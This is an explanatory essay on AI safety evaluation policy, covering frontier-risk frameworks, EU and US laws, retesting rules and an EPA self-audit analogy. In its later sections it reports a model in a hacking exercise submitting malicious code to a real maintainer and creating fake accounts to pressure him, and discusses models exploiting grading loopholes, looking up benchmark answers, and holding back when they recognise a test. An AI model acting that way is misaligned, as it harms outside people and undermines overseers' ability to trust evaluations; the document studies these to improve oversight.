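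Even before the rewrite, Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted how hard it is to get reliable answers from surveys like those Anthropic had used, and said the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

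The current threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that a steady pace could simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement.

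Anthropic met the threshold soon after narrowing it. In early November, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon cross the threshold but had not found that any current model had done so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. By November 10, the wording had changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met", according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

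Under the policy, crossing this threshold brings planned measures such as keeping logs of all critical AI development, but no automatic pause. If Anthropic removes important details from a public Risk Report about a model that crosses it, it must let an outside reviewer see the fuller version.

Anthropic went further on November 30, when it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei described the six-week training delay as proactive and not a response to a specific risk. The delay is a real sacrifice for the company, but the policy did not require it, so Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

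### The European Union

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the code's Safety and Security chapter is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

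The Code comes closest to making a failed evaluation stop a release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), Measure 4.2 requires companies to base decisions about developing, releasing or using a model on whether its risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, or add protections, and then reassess the risks before going ahead.

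But the company defines what risk is acceptable. It must set risk tiers in its framework and justify them, and the European Commission's AI Office can question its reasoning. In a sample framework by METR (2025), the company compares its results with the tiers, adds a safety margin for uncertainty and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. The Code would oblige the developer with the score of 53 to act on the result if it had set its limit at 50 hacking tasks, but not if it had set the limit at 60.

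The Code also has something close to grounds for reopening. A company must update its risk assessment if it has reason to think that the old one no longer holds, for example because:

- the model's abilities, tools or uses have changed materially
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss
- better evaluation methods have appeared, or something has undermined the earlier tests

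These grounds apply to both passing and failing results. The company must send the AI Office a detailed report on a model when it brings the model to market, and must keep its records for at least ten years afterwards. It does not have to send this report for a model that fails and never goes on sale.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Code itself creates no separate penalties.

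### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic noted that developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments before they deploy a powerful new model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A high score in a planned hacking test is not in itself such an incident, so the developer would not have to report its score of 53 as one.

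A company that violates its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes any consequence promised in the framework enforceable, but the law does not prescribe what the consequence must be. A company may also change its framework if it publishes and explains any material change within 30 days. It could therefore raise its threshold after a bad result, but it would have to disclose the change.

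Violations may also be hard to find. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

The best-known frameworks also may not be the ones the law enforces. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anthropic says the voluntary policy can then describe best practice even where this differs from the law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May for California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a company that will write one document for the law and another "for real". Because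 breaking a voluntary document has no legal penalty, it can be more ambitious, but the public has less assurance that the company will follow it.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and can be fined up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the condition that it be amended to remove the ban and bring it close to California's law. Like SB 53, the amended Act does not prohibit developers from releasing a model that fails a test.

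### Bills in the US Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the news site Transformer described three federal proposals that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. As of December 4, 2026, none had become law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The developer with the score of 53 would have to persuade someone outside the company, and silence or delay would no longer help it. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also includes the power to block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

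The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which could let them see results a developer decides not to publish. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

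For now, federal oversight depends largely on companies' cooperation. Several companies, including Anthropic, have signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump to police their own models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations.

### What is binding today

California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, and the EU Code requires a fuller report to the AI Office. A developer can keep a bad result private if it doesn't release the model outside the company, even if the state receives a confidential summary of the risk.

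The Code's ten-year rule on keeping records applies to models that reach the European market. Neither the Code nor the two state laws explicitly require a developer to count its evaluation attempts, so a full account of the final evaluation could still leave out earlier runs.

A signatory of the Code must not proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, and a large developer in California must keep the promises in the framework that state law requires it to write. In both cases, the developer largely decides which results count as bad. A promise made only in a voluntary policy is less binding, though a company that misleads customers or investors about it may be liable under other laws.

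**Blocking a second assessment.** No framework or law described here stops a company from repeating an assessment, and the Code expects a new one after a company adds protections. But SB 53 could already enforce a limit on retests if a developer wrote one into its legal framework. A developer that had promised to run the 100 hacking tasks once and count the result could be fined for quietly running them again and using the lower score. To drop the promise lawfully, it would have to amend the framework and publish its reasons.

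## Should a failed AI safety evaluation be final?

No law requires a developer to run a safety test once and accept the result. The argument for requiring this has three premises. First, tests are noisy, so a dangerous model will sometimes pass. Second, the developer gains from a pass, so it has a reason to keep testing until it gets one. Third, a false pass does more harm than a false fail, so it is better to accept some false fails than to allow repeated attempts.

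### How well the premises hold up

There is strong evidence that evaluation results are noisy, but noise is also a reason to doubt the first result. By itself, noise supports counting every result. It supports making the first result final only if the developer can choose which results count.

Developers gain from a pass, since a fail can delay a product or require expensive safeguards. They also have reasons to avoid a false pass, such as lawsuits, lost customers and their employees' fears. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for further tests, and OpenAI restricted Astra before it was sure the model was dangerous. But a rule also has to work for the least careful developer. The developer's wish for a pass would matter much less if an independent assessor decided whether to test again, chose the tasks and counted every result.

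Whether a false pass does more harm than a false fail depends on what follows each result. If a fail only leads to tighter security and monitoring, a false fail wastes some time and money. It does far more harm if it keeps a model that finds software flaws away from people who defend hospitals' computer systems. After a false pass, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

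Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this comparison into a standard of evidence. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the odds that the model is unsafe are O to 1 before the test. The developer should deploy only if the results cut those odds by a factor of at least L × O. If L is 100 and the odds start even, the results must cut the odds a hundredfold. A test that unsafe models pass 10% of the time and safe ones pass 90% of the time cuts the odds only ninefold with each pass. Two independent passes would cut them 81-fold, which is still not enough.

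Together, the premises make a good case against letting the developer pick its best result, but they don't justify a complete ban on retesting failed models.

### Comparing four rules

The table uses the same pass rates of 10% and 90%. The middle columns assume independent results, while the last two assume that repeated attempts share half the variance of their error.

| Rule | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes | Unsafe, half the error shared | Safe, half the error shared |
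| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test, and the result is final | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Up to five attempts, and any pass counts | 41% | over 99.9% | 29% | 99% |
| One test, then two required passes after a fail | 10.9% | 98.1% | 12% | 95% |
| Two required passes from the start | 1% | 81% | 3% | 83% |

Under the rule that requires two passes after a fail, an unsafe model passes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1², or 10.9%, and a safe model with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9², or 98.1%. Compared with a single final test, this rule passes about eight in ten of the safe models that would have failed, and raises the share of unsafe models that pass by less than one percentage point.

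Which rule is best depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose half of all models are unsafe and test results are independent. If a false pass does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a false fail, requiring two passes from the start has the lowest expected harm of the four rules. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it is better to test once and require two passes after a fail. If only one model in ten is unsafe, the threshold rises to about 16 times. Leaving aside the cost of testing, a single final test does not have the lowest expected harm in either case.

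If attempts shared all their error, the four rules would give identical results, and only a different test could correct a mistake.

### Faulty tests and hidden abilities

A fail can also be wrong because the test was faulty. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists common problems that can distort a score. In a test for dangerous abilities, where a high score is a fail, most of them make a false pass more likely:

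| Problem | Usual effect on the score | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model exploits a loophole in a task or its grading | Too high | False fail |
| The answers were in the training data | Too high | False fail |
| Some tasks are impossible because files or tools are missing | Too low | False pass |
| The model refuses to attempt tasks | Too low | False pass |
| The model has poor tools or too small a budget | Too low | False pass |
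| The model recognises the test and holds back | Too low | False pass |

Loopholes are the best reason to reopen a failed evaluation. NIST treats any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent as a measurement problem, even if the model broke no explicit rule. It reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

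The effect can be larger. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 hours once reviewers stopped counting successes achieved by exploiting loopholes. If a safety framework had set its limit at 10 hours, that review would have been a sound reason to overturn a fail. In a hacking test, though, the assessor should look at how the model cheated, because breaking into the grading program may itself show the ability the test was meant to detect.

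Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, because it understates what a model can do. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the budget in one hacking evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says such a score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A developer whose model passed on the small budget by solving 47 tasks should therefore worry that the model would fail on the larger one. A developer whose model failed by solving 53 cannot use the same finding to argue for a pass. That developer could argue that no real attacker would have such a large budget, but it should have settled that question before the test.

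Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, by hiding an ability or following rules they would break elsewhere. Either would make a passing result less trustworthy, but a model that fails despite recognising the test has still shown what it can do.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) builds this difference into a proposal for regulation. A developer that relies on tests to show that its model is safe would have to publish and defend its assumptions, such as that it has considered every important way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and that it has brought out the model's full ability. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger, or if outside experts found the assumptions poorly justified. But Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of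 these assumptions, so a strict version of the rule could halt much advanced AI development whatever the scores were.

### What a clean test can show

Kaur gives a less sweeping answer by calculating how much evidence a clean test provides. The calculation compares the possibility that a model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate with the possibility that it does so at half that rate. The table shows what the assessor learns if the model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the number in a widely used benchmark.

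| Worrying rate | Factor by which the clean test favours the lower rate | Clean prompts needed for a factor of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 13.7 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 92,097 |

A clean test is thus good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. After 520 clean answers, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.57% on prompts like those in the test. A rate of 0.5% would still mean 5,000 harmful answers per million such prompts. The bound also doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts, and benchmark prompts can be very unlike those real users write.

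If the question is whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, one reproducible example is strong evidence that it can. As Kaur points out, when such outputs are rare, clean results are almost no evidence that it cannot. This is a reason to let a sound failing result stand longer than a passing one.

Skilled testers can make a pass more informative. Suppose a team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. About 4,400 clean prompts would provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. But the campaign counts as one trial even if the team makes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. The team also has to show that its methods work by trying them on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Otherwise, a pass may only mean that the testers were not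 good enough.

### Would binding results discourage testing?

A developer can avoid a binding fail by not testing, or by testing too weakly to find anything. Polluting companies have faced a similar choice for decades, because regulators and opponents in court may use a company's own audit against it. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) modelled the problem in *Environmental Self-Auditing* and concluded that fines should depend on how much effort a company put into investigating itself.

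Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower fines to companies that report their own violations. A fine usually has one part that recovers what the company gained from the violation and another that reflects the violation's gravity. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it within 21 days, corrected it (usually within 60 days) and met several other conditions. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

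Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *A Look at EPA's Audit Policy and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. But most of what they disclosed was minor, at least in the early years. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined cases from 1994 to 1999 and found that 91.5% of self-reported violations concerned reports or record-keeping, compared with 17% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Proposed fines averaged $5,674 per violation for self-reported cases and $17,800 for ordinary administrative ones.

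The structure of the fines may explain the pattern. Suppose gravity makes up a share x of the fine, and the company thinks the agency has a probability p of finding the violation on its own. A company that reports pays a share 1 − x of the fine, and one that stays quiet pays a share p on average, so reporting is worthwhile only if p is greater than 1 − x. When the telephone company GTE disclosed that it had not told authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, gravity accounted for 98% of the potential fine, so reporting made sense if the chance of discovery was above 2%. For a leak where gravity was half the fine, the chance would have to be above 50%.

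Pfaff and Sanchirico lacked the data to test this explanation. Companies may instead have reported small violations to distract the agency from larger ones, or looked for missing paperwork because that is cheaper than looking for leaks.

When an AI developer fails an evaluation, its main loss is usually a delayed release, and forgiving a fine would not make up for that. Lenient fines might therefore lead developers to reveal small problems but not the most serious ones. For severe dangers, it would be safer to make the evaluation compulsory and treat a missing result as a fail, so that a developer gains nothing by not testing. The assessor would also have to check the quality of the elicitation, since a compulsory test can still be weak.

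Under the EPA's policy, a company that qualifies pays a smaller fine but must still fix the problem. AI regulators could likewise promise not to fine a developer for dangers it discovers in early tests, while still requiring safeguards against them.

In Michigan, a factory could get immunity for violations found in an audit only if it had told the state about the audit beforehand (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2012, *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*). An AI regulator could similarly protect only the tests that a developer registered in advance. The evidence that such audits improve compliance is mixed. Evans and colleagues describe one study in which companies with audit programmes complied better with air pollution rules, but in another, audits had no significant long-term effect on compliance with hazardous waste rules.

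### Investigating a fail without replacing it

UK AISI recently re-examined a bad result to find its cause. In July 2026, it had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. The model had real internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI reported no real-world harm.

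There was a possible excuse for the model's behaviour. It had described the maintainer as simulated, and UK AISI had asked readers to interpret the incident with caution, partly because of its own design choices. Simply repeating the exercise could not have shown whether a mistaken belief had caused the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, therefore replayed the incident in a simulation:

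1. They took the summary that the model would have had of its own earlier work just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.
3. They let the model continue, with another program inventing the results of its actions so that it could not reach the internet.
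4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

Mythos 5 continued to attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions, although it usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. There would have been good reason to blame the misleading set-up if the attacks had stopped once the model had accurate information. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

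The replay strengthened the first finding, though it could have weakened it. It has limits, since the simulation may have affected the model's behaviour, the researchers relied on another AI model to classify the results, and they worked for the institute that had run the original exercise. However, Anthropic published its own analysis, and UK AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

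No finding from the replay would have erased the July result. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) presents the work as an attempt to learn how alignment failures contributed to the incident. A developer with a failed model could do the same kind of research as often as it liked, provided the failing result stayed in force in the meantime.

### When a retrained model counts as new

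Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. A later version, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, or one run in 300. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that somebody was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 had done in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

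They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5's result should therefore stand, and Mythos 5.1's near-perfect score should count as encouraging but incomplete evidence about that model.

It is harder to say when a model has changed enough to deserve a new evaluation. OpenAI defines the tested configuration as the exact system and conditions, not just the model's name. If every new configuration counted as a new model, developers could escape a fail with a trivial change, but they would have no reason to repair a failed model if retrained versions never counted as new.

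The assessor can avoid both problems by treating passes and fails differently. A pass should lapse after any change that could plausibly increase the danger, such as better tools, a larger budget or weaker safeguards, even if the weights stay the same. A fail should carry over to the next version until the developer explains what it changed and why that should reduce the danger, and shows the reduction on fresh tasks. Fresh tasks are needed because training against the old ones can lower the score without removing the ability.

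The same update could be large enough to cancel a pass but too small to clear a fail. In both cases, the party that claims a model is safe has to provide the evidence, though developers might call the difference unfair. Developers update their models often, so an assessor could use a short test for small changes. The assessor should compare each version with the last one that went through a full evaluation. Otherwise, a developer could make a large change through a series of small ones without triggering one.

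### A possible rule and its weak points

A rule that keeps fails in force but allows for correction might work as follows:

1. The assessor logs every official result, and a fail triggers the promised safeguards immediately.
2. The developer can ask to reopen a fail only by documenting a fault in the test that could have changed the result, or by presenting a materially changed model.
3. Someone independent of the developer decides whether to grant the request.
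4. The assessor uses fresh tasks for the re-evaluation.
5. Each version gets at most one re-evaluation, in which it must pass on two separate sets of tasks.
6. A pass expires after six months. It expires sooner if the model changes materially, causes a serious incident or turns out to have abilities that the original test missed.

A lower score on an unofficial rerun would not be enough for the developer that scored 53 to reopen the result, but a proven grading error might be.

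If results are independent, an unsafe model would pass between 10% and 10.9% of the time under this rule, depending on how many failed results the decision-maker reopened. For the most severe dangers, the assessor could require two passes in the first evaluation as well. Even if every failed model got a re-evaluation, an unsafe model would then pass 2% of the time and a safe one 96% of the time. Both figures are better than those for a single test, although the assessor might need four sets of tasks.

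Logging every official result could lead developers to test unofficially. Any danger they found that way and kept to themselves would be missing from the log.

The grounds for reopening may be too easy to meet. Complicated tests nearly always contain some fault, and a developer with a failed model has a strong incentive to find one, as a drug manufacturer does when it looks for a laboratory error that would save a batch. The fault must be serious enough to have changed the result, but even a minor fault could meet that requirement when the score is only a few points over the threshold. However, a stricter list of grounds could exclude a real fault that nobody had foreseen.

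An independent decision-maker might be too cautious. People would blame it for approving a model that later did harm, but would rarely find out that it had held back a safe one. Deadlines, published reasons and a right to appeal would help.

New tasks can be harder or easier than the old ones, so the assessor also has to run the model version that failed on them. That adds to the cost, and there may not be enough experts to keep writing good tasks about the most dangerous subjects.

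A developer who can keep presenting new versions can easily evade a fixed limit on re-evaluations, so the limit depends on the judgement of whoever decides what counts as a material change. The limit also leaves a few safe models with a permanent fail, about 2% if every failed model gets its one re-evaluation.

Letting a pass expire would do little once people have downloaded a model's weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or add safeguards to every copy. A pass for an open-weight model is in effect permanent, so the assessor should demand stronger evidence before giving one.
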